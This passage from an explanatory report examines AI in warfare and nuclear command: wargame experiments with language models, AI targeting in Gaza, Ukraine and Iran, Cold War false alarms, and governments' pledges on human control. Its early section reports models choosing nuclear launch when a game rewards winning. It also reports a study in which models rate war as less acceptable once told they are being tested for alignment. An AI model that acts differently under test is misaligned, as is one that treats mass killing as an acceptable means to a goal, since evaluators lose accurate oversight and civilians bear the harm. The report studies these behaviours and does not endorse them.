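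The language of the reasoning mattered most. Given an English prompt in the already-winning case, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent also found, without looking for it, that adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, about as large an effect as switching languages.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and the model's reasoning did mention civilians and moral consequences more often in Japanese. But nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check this explanation, and the prompts were translated by a Claude model, which may have affected the results. Using a language other than English also didn't always reduce launches. In runs where it was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 53% of the time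 in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

### Rewards, fiction and newer models

Critics could object that these games reward aggression. GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, so comparing its results can show how much the task affects the model's behavior.

| Task given to GPT-5.2 | Measure | Result |
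|---|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or above | 17% of appearances |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or above | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent's contest, already winning, in English | Launched | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use | under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because models have many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one in a question. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the others, would use them at least once in about 28% of such games, which is still far below 100%. The models used nuclear weapons most where the rules awarded points for it and did not penalize deaths. Their rates in these games are therefore weak evidence of how often they would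 recommend nuclear use to a government, but they do show that a model told to win may treat mass killing as an acceptable means.

Models may also act differently when they think a scenario is fictional. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. That framing probably makes them more willing to launch. But in the eight-nation game, the models were told that their actions had real consequences, and they still escalated. They may not have believed this, however, because the nations were named after colours.

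Models can also become less willing to start a war when they suspect they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the score for 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, whereas civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it. If a model reacts this way whenever it recognises a safety test, such tests will make it look more peaceful than it is in use.

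Chupilkin's study is also the best available answer to the complaint that the models in these experiments are out of date. Its 20 models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than anything in Payne's tournament, and they were still very sensitive to wording. But Chupilkin asked them a single question, with no opponent and no nuclear weapons, so the study can't show whether newer models would still turn to nuclear weapons as a deadline approached. Developers have since released even newer models.

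### Advice to commanders

An officer is more likely to ask a language model to draft options than to let it choose one, and inconsistent answers matter most when it is drafting options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers each ask it once, at least one will probably see that recommendation without knowing that it is unusual. A decision-support system could avoid this by asking the question several times in different wordings and showing how the answers vary. This would reveal inconsistency but not a consistent bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the benchmark's escalation questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

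Predictions about an opponent need the same care. A model asked what North Korea will do may predict nuclear threats more often than it does for any other country. The benchmark can't show whether this reflects good judgement or a stereotype from the training text. If it is a stereotype, it would raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack and so make striking first look more reasonable.

The instructions that a contractor or staff officer writes into such a system also become a kind of policy, because a sentence or two can change its recommendations more than a change of government might. A de-escalation prompt is easy to write, but someone could just as easily replace it with one that encourages escalation. Buyers would therefore have to test the complete system, with its actual instructions and documents, instead of relying on good results for the underlying model, and they would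 have to repeat the tests after each update.

None of these experiments tested whether a model's recommendation changes an official's decision. People in the aircraft-identification experiments sometimes accepted wrong advice from a machine, a form of automation bias, but they had only seconds to decide and no colleagues to consult. Jensen and colleagues list studies of how models influence officials among the work still to do. Such a study would need officials to play the same crisis with and without a model's advice, including some advice that the researchers knew to be bad.

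## AI in recent wars: what has been observed

Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza since 2021, and Ukrainian and American forces have since used it to find or hit targets. Most of the evidence comes from armies, manufacturers and anonymous insiders. No army has published a comparison of similar units fighting with and without AI, which would be the best way to measure its effect.

### From sensor to strike

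The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to sort drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which profits from the system. An attack that uses such software goes through six steps:

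1. The software collects radar signals, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models detect possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one for an analyst to check.
3. The software ranks the targets and proposes aircraft or missiles for each, showing the distance, fuel and time to strike.
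4. An officer approves or rejects the strike.
5. The weapon travels to the target, in some cases with software on board that steers it over the last stretch.
6. The software helps assess the damage. Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Much of the saving comes early in the process. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. They did not face enemy fire or data jamming, and the comparison covers speed and output better than it covers mistakes. But even if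 a real war required five times as many people, a cell using Maven would still need 95% fewer staff than the 2003 cell.

Faster software puts more pressure on the officer who approves a strike. Suppose preparing and approving a strike takes ten hours, including one hour of human checking. If AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, the process takes about 65 minutes, 60 of which are checking. A commander who wants an even faster process has little left to cut except the checking.

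### Guided drones in Ukraine

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video link until they crash into the target. Hills can block the link, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, and Russian jammers can cut it within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. With final-approach guidance, the pilot picks a target and flips a switch, often from outside the jammer's range. Software then follows the target in the camera image and flies the drone into it without the link. Because a person chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

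The success rates below come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. The costs are illustrative and assume $500 for a drone plus $100 for a guidance module, the top of the price range given for one Ukrainian company's module.

| Who steers the last approach | Reported success rate | Drones per success | Cost per success |
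|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | $2,500–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,000–1,700 |
| Software, after a pilot picks the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $750–860 |

CSIS got the rates from Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The officers want more of these drones and the makers want to sell them, so both have an interest in reporting a large difference. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on the figures, though they may have been repeating the same estimate. A drone counted as successful if it hit within a "reasonable radius", and such a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

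The software succeeds at least three and a half times as often as a typical pilot, but it may succeed only about one and a half times as often as a highly skilled one. Part of the AI's advantage therefore comes from replacing training, since soldiers can learn the automated functions in a day or less. That is still a large benefit for an army short of people.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, so AI can't explain most of what drones had done there by then. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an ambition to raise the share to half, or about a million drones, and said this would increase killing power twelvefold. But if half of an equally large fleet hit three or four times as often, the whole fleet would hit only 2 to 2.5 times as often. Ukraine's long-range attacks on oil refineries also depend less on AI than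 they seem to. The drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks can fly parts of its route by itself, but planners first prepare a 15- to 20-page mission plan, and operators steer most of the final approach.

### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones hit bombers that Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities and that can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten of those were destroyed.

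AI seems to have played a supporting part in Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. Ukraine said that each drone had its own pilot, connected through Russian mobile phone networks, and that software could take over if the signal failed. The attack depended mostly on smuggling, surprise, cheap drones and the bombers being parked in the open. Ukraine didn't need AI to find the bombers, because they were visible in satellite images.

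The attack was nevertheless a form of counterforce, carried out with conventional weapons by a country that has no nuclear ones. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It had lost some aircraft from the most exposed part of its nuclear forces, but its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. In terms of the first-strike inequality, the raid hardly changed the losses either side could expect in a nuclear war. Russia might have reacted differently to a similar attack on its early-warning radars or mobile launchers, especially if it had feared that a larger attack would follow.

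### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use a program called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to suggest buildings, tunnels and other structures that may belong to an armed group. Another program, Lavender, assesses people. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool that is either Lavender or something very similar. Its developers train it on data about people the army already suspects of being militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The program learns what the suspects have in common, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspects.

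A person's score can rise if they are in a chat group with a known militant or often change phones or addresses. Frequent changes would become a much less reliable clue in a war, because civilians who flee their homes also change addresses and lose phones. A program trained before October 2023 could therefore have produced more false alarms just as the army began to rely on it most.

Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff who had championed the technology, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. His figures don't measure how good the targets were, and they don't account for all of the early bombing. On 2 November 2023, the IDF said in a press release that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, the machine would have generated only about 2,600 new targets in the 26 days since the Hamas attack. Most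 of the rest probably came from lists that analysts had built over years, unless the system was by then running much faster.

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave a darker account to Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war despite knowing that about 10% of cases were errors. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, a pace at which one person could approve the whole list in about five working weeks.

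The 10% probably means that a tenth of the people Lavender marked, up to 3,700, were wrongly marked. It can't be a false-alarm rate for the whole population, because a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people is 200,000. Wrongly marking 3,700 people out of two million would be a false-alarm rate of only about 0.2%, so this is another example of the base-rate problem.

The army's defenders and critics disagree about how much checking followed. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people, reported that reviews took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a Lavender prediction with two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people familiar with the system said the army cut this to one when the war began, and another said officers sometimes skipped the work. Many of these sources were anonymous, and some had a motive to blame the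 reorganisation that put AI at the centre of Israeli intelligence, because they had opposed it.

The IDF (2024) calls reports that these systems choose targets by themselves "completely false". In a statement updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. By the IDF's account, an analyst must identify each target, another officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians. The IDF has also said that its tools have reduced collateral damage, but it has published no data that would let outsiders check this.

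The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe what some units did in the first weeks. Under those rules, an analyst who looks at a name for 20 seconds has formally identified the target. The reports of shortened checks deserve some weight because two investigations found evidence of them, though their sources may overlap. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

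Nobody can say how many civilians died because of AI. Common Dreams recounts an investigation of a classified Israeli database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the official Palestinian death toll was 52,928. The investigators concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians, but this figure treats as civilians any fighters Israel had not identified by name. Human decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept also changed. A former IDF legal adviser told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-ranking militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony and criticises the army's conduct, put the limit in this war at about 15 for a low-ranking militant. More people would have died under a looser limit even without AI, but AI made low-ranking militants much easier to find, so the army could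 apply that limit far more often.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. The White House, which wanted to show that the campaign was succeeding, counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, compared official figures in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) and found that the United States and Israel hit about twice as many targets in the first days as Israel had at the start of its war in Gaza.

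Maven was only one cause of the rapid pace of strikes. Two powerful air forces were attacking at once, with large stocks of bombs and missiles. The White House's total averages about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's figure, which suggests that the opening strikes drew on a list prepared in advance. Maven's contribution is probably clearer in how quickly planners could match weapons to targets and replace the targets they had hit. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI turned work that took hours or days into seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

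On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. Other counts go as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit, but four months later the government still had not directly accepted blame.

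The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base. A fence had separated them since some time between 2013 and 2016, and American records still described the school as a military site. Journalists have since reported several ways in which the mistake could have come to light:

- An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody involved in the strike saw it because the computer systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
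- The targeting software carried warnings to re-check old intelligence. Officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, as recounted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

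Early reports on the deadly school strike in Iran mostly cleared the AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from outdated information. People involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. If their account is correct, this would be a wartime case of automation bias. By late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

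These explanations are compatible. People made the original error, the software passed it on, and others had little time or reason to question it. Mistaken strikes also happened before Maven had language models. Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It argues that the danger is bad data, which AI spreads faster and more widely.

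A faster pace of strikes leads to more such errors even if the information about each target is as reliable as before. Suppose one target record in a thousand is out of date in a way that would get civilians killed. A day with 100 strikes would then have about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake, and a day with 1,000 strikes about a 63% chance. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them.

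AI might also have prevented the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. The Post's investigation of Gaza described software that the Israelis used to look for buried rocket launchers by detecting tiny changes across years of such images. The same technique could flag every building whose surroundings had changed since an analyst last checked it, but this would help only if commanders waited for someone to look at the results.

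### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025. According to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), an Indian officer later acknowledged that India had used an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94%. Nazir and Imtiaz, who both trained in Pakistan, infer that one strike in seventeen was potentially wrong. That follows only if the figure is the share of strikes that hit the correct target. It might instead describe how well the system classified radar signals or forecast where equipment would be. An army promoting its own technology also has a reason to choose a flattering measure.

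Nazir and Imtiaz find a more direct link to nuclear risk in false information. After India struck Pakistan on 10 May, an AI-generated recording spread on social media in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields also spread. Nazir and Imtiaz cite no evidence that either government acted on the recording. The two countries agreed to stop fighting that day, after senior officers spoke by telephone. With a direct line between commanders, each side can ask the other whether such a recording is real.

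### Deterrence and escalation

Israel is the clearest case of an AI-equipped defender that failed to deter an attack. In 2021 its commanders publicly celebrated what they called the first AI war, and Hamas attacked two years later. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason the attack surprised Israel. The intelligence unit had moved people into engineering and cut Arabic specialists. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Other failures contributed, and Hamas may have been willing to accept almost any retaliation.

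The war in Ukraine is a poor test of whether AI-equipped defences deter invasion, because Russia invaded in 2022, before Ukraine had many AI-guided drones. Such drones have since increased Russia's losses when it attacks, which is how deterrence by denial should work, yet Russia has kept attacking. A government that has already committed its army and reputation is harder to deter than one still deciding whether to invade. Studying wars also biases the evidence towards failures of deterrence, because if AI-equipped defences deterred a government from attacking, there was no war to observe.

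Gaza provides the best evidence that faster targeting can intensify a war. According to two people familiar with the operation, the IDF's list of targets ran low early in the campaign, and the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a pause. Supporters of the technology expect the opposite. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a pro-Israel research group, argues that finding enemy weapons faster makes wars shorter and less deadly. The war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when he said this, though nobody knows how long it would have lasted without AI. There is less evidence that AI draws new countries into wars or leads governments to start them, since political leaders made those decisions for other reasons.

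None of these wars led to the use of nuclear weapons, but that is weak evidence of safety. If each of the four had carried a 10% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 66% chance of no nuclear use in any of them. The evidence is also weak because Hamas, Iran and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so their opponents didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from them. Only India and Pakistan could each have retaliated against the other with nuclear weapons, and they stopped fighting after four days.

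The more worrying case is a nuclear-armed state that is quickly losing a conventional war. More than 2,000 of the targets the United States attacked in Iran were command-and-control sites, the largest category the White House listed. A nuclear power under a similar attack could lose communications it also needs for its nuclear forces, and might not be able to tell whether the attacker was trying to disarm it.

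## Near misses and official policy on AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command can fail when its communications are attacked, but it has also failed when nobody was attacking. At least four times between 1979 and 1983, American or Soviet warning computers reported a nuclear attack that wasn't happening. These false alarms show how officers responded to a machine's error when the stakes were real, which no experiment can reproduce. How a modern AI system would have performed in their place can only be inferred.

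### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post left without him. Officers then checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended after about six minutes. A training simulation of an attack had got into the live warning system.

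On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed a few incoming missiles, then many more, then none. Bomber crews started their engines. Screens at other command posts showed different numbers, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The false alarm recurred three days later. NORAD constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had turned some of the zeros into twos.

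Ordinary error-checking code would have caught the bad chip, so the 1980 alarms are a weak argument for AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that looks for odd sensor readings as a possible safeguard, and such software might also have detected that the screens disagreed with the radars. The 1979 alarm would have been harder for AI to recognize as false. Developers have to train attack-recognition software largely on simulated attacks, and the false data in 1979 were a simulated attack. A modern system might have classified them as a real attack with high confidence. The officers avoided that mistake because they could still ask the radar stations directly.

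### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring a new network of infrared satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

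Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. Still, he put the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

His argument about the five missiles greatly changes the result of the base-rate calculation. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm had about a 91% chance of being real, or odds of 10:1. Suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 50% of false alarms would show so few. The odds that the alarm is real then fall by a factor of 50, to 1:5, or a chance of about 17%.

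Modern software would probably have handled the sunlight better, because it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches, as Agahi describes. But the satellite network was new and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was rare, so a program trained on its data might have had no similar example to learn from. Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning is harder to automate, because it depended on what American leaders would plausibly do. A programmer could write a rule that dismisses small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a small attack on the leadership. A less sceptical officer, given a single figure such as "98% likely", might have passed the warning on.

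Petrov's job was to report alarms, and he could not launch missiles himself. His superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had reported it as real, so nobody can say how close it came to causing a war. They later reprimanded him for failing to keep up his logbook.

### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union introduced a system called Perimeter, which Westerners usually call the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a detailed account. It worked in this order:

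1. In a crisis, senior leaders switched the system on.
2. Sensors checked for light, ground shock and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, it went no further.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

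Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter that would work without officers, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved real. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, defended the system on these grounds. None of the four false alarms alone could have triggered Perimeter, because no warheads exploded. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter the United States.

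AI would probably make the sensor checks more accurate, for example by distinguishing a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a large conventional bomb. It could help much less in working out why the links were silent, since the leaders might be dead or a cyberattack or conventional strike might only have cut the cables. Replacing the officers with AI would make the system more dangerous because the officers could refuse or wait. They were still a weak safeguard, since people in a sealed bunker would know little beyond what the system reported.

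### What the surviving cases leave out

Four alarms that ended peacefully, like the recent wars that stayed conventional, are too few to show how dangerous such events are. A 1980 report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater covers a larger set, about 150 alarms over 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks. If each had carried a 2% risk of war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been only about 5%. The average risk was therefore probably below 2%, but 1% would fit the record reasonably well.

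Even this may be too reassuring. If one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the list, so every list that exists describes alarms that ended well.

The famous cases also make human judgement look better than machines, because an officer who overrules a computer makes a better story than software that discards a false track. Officers who nearly turned a harmless signal into a crisis have good reason to keep quiet about it. Secrecy hides most of the other cases. Petrov's story and the details of Perimeter became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet state had collapsed. No comparable public record of false alarms exists for China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

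### Where AI is entering nuclear command

Nuclear command has used automation since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts that the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and that by the 1970s American satellites could detect a missile's plume automatically. The United States is now replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which makes it easier to add AI. The table separates documented uses from those that officials, companies or analysts have only announced or proposed.

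| Function | On record | Planned, proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Radars and satellites detect and track launches semi-automatically | Machine-learning software that removes false missile tracks |
| Intelligence | US Strategic Command uses AI to analyse large data streams | Tools that connect satellite, radar and other data to find threats |
| Planning | AI helps plan conventional strikes | Tools that model a rival's reactions or revise nuclear options after an attack |
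| Communications | Research on software that defends military networks | Automatic rerouting of messages around jamming or damage |
| Maintenance | Little public detail | Forecasts of when antennas and other equipment will fail |

In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing the software for false tracks for the US Space Force, according to Agahi. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for the tools that connect different kinds of data. Neither fact is evidence that such software is already used in deciding whether the country is under attack.

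American commanders have become more enthusiastic about AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. This is stronger than General Cotton's language a year earlier, which was mostly about what the command would do. But the 2026 statement is about analyzing data across the whole command and doesn't mention launch decisions. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

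Hays also ranks possible uses by risk. Maintenance forecasts and training simulators rank low. Software that sorts information for leaders or reroutes messages ranks in the middle, because it could leave out a key report or bypass an important official. The highest-risk uses are launching without human approval and basing launch-on-warning decisions on software nobody can check. The middle group deserves more attention than it gets, because a government could adopt all of it without breaking a promise to keep people in charge of launches.

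### What governments have promised

The plainest promises come from the United States, China, Britain and France, four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

| Date | Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, restated since | Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The advice leaders receive and the order they give |
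| 16 November 2024 | United States and China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" | Carrying out the president's decision |
| March 2025 | General Cotton | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | The advice and the order |

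The US-China statement is the narrowest of these. A president who made the final decision alone, based on a warning that no person had examined, would satisfy it. The British and French wording would rule that out if "informing" includes assessing warning data, but none of the pledges defines human control. The American law is a statement of policy that uses the word "should".

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) goes further. It demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

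No nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that eight states voted against it in the earlier committee vote, including six with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). Three of the six had already endorsed its central principle. They may have objected to its scope, since parts of nuclear command systems have run automatically for decades. Washington also dislikes international rules on AI in general. It objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it saw the text as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", as Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. That resolution passed by 167 votes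 to 5, according to the United Nations.

The United States and China have since agreed on new communication channels but made few new written commitments. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

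In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said the agreement applied to "any military decisions" and then referred to "major military actions". The narrower version would not cover most targeting in a conventional war. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is evidence that both leaders find the principle acceptable, or at least useful to endorse, but it gives officers no instructions to follow.

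On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Nearly everyone who writes about AI in nuclear command supports human control, but they disagree about what it requires. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that the meaning of human control becomes unclear when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI speeds up events so much that people need AI to keep up.

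Time is the most obvious limit. A president with a few minutes to decide can ask only a few questions, and a recommendation already on the screen will influence which ones. Engineers have sometimes deliberately slowed nuclear systems down. The coded locks on American weapons add a delay that allows a final human check, and Hays points out that AI tuned for speed would work against this. He suggests that a screen could show a leader the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a single option to approve or reject.

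Filtering is harder to notice. In 1979, officers could compare their screens with reports from the radar stations. They could not have done this if software had already merged the two. Adding more people does not solve this problem, because officers who look at the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake.

Officers may be more likely to trust software out of habit when it is very accurate, as the research on automation bias suggested. Suppose a warning system gives an officer two assessments a week, about the rate of alarms in the Hart and Goldwater report, and is right 999 times in 1,000. Over a three-year posting, the officer would read about 310 assessments and have a 73% chance of never seeing a wrong one. If the software were right only 90% of the time, the officer would see about 30 mistakes and learn to check its assessments. Petrov's system was too new for him to have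 got used to trusting it.

The human role still matters. People stopped all four false alarms described above, and a clear rule that a person must decide gives an officer grounds to refuse. But to use those grounds, the officer needs enough time, an independent source of information and some practice in disagreeing with the machine's output.

### Making control something a state can test

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that account for AI, because AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that a system would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test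 it adequately before use.

Reviewers could start by recreating the historical false alarms. They could feed a realistic training attack into the system, corrupt the messages between command posts, or add sunlight reflections that the software had never processed. They could also give crews deliberately wrong assessments during exercises and count how many they reject. Hays recommends independent audits, attacks by friendly hackers and continuous checks, and warns that companies' control of their own software and secrecy between programmes hinder these measures.

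To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm. Decades of sensor recordings could supply them, although few would come from a severe crisis. The hit rate is much harder to establish without recordings of real attacks. Missile tests and space launches help, but they seldom involve hundreds of missiles and an enemy jamming the sensors. Each major software update would also require new tests.

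States could share testing methods without sharing the software. Perry World House (2026) argues that AI's commercial origins make this easier, because many testing standards are already public and a government can refer to them without revealing a secret programme. It also rejects the complaint that AI changes too fast for agreements to last, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology and an agreement reached now could still shape how they use it. Hays proposes talks on banning fully automated launch, a formal requirement for human involvement, and a hotline between the two sides' AI systems. The hotline could help resolve a misunderstanding between the systems quickly, but it would also give an attacker a new way into them.

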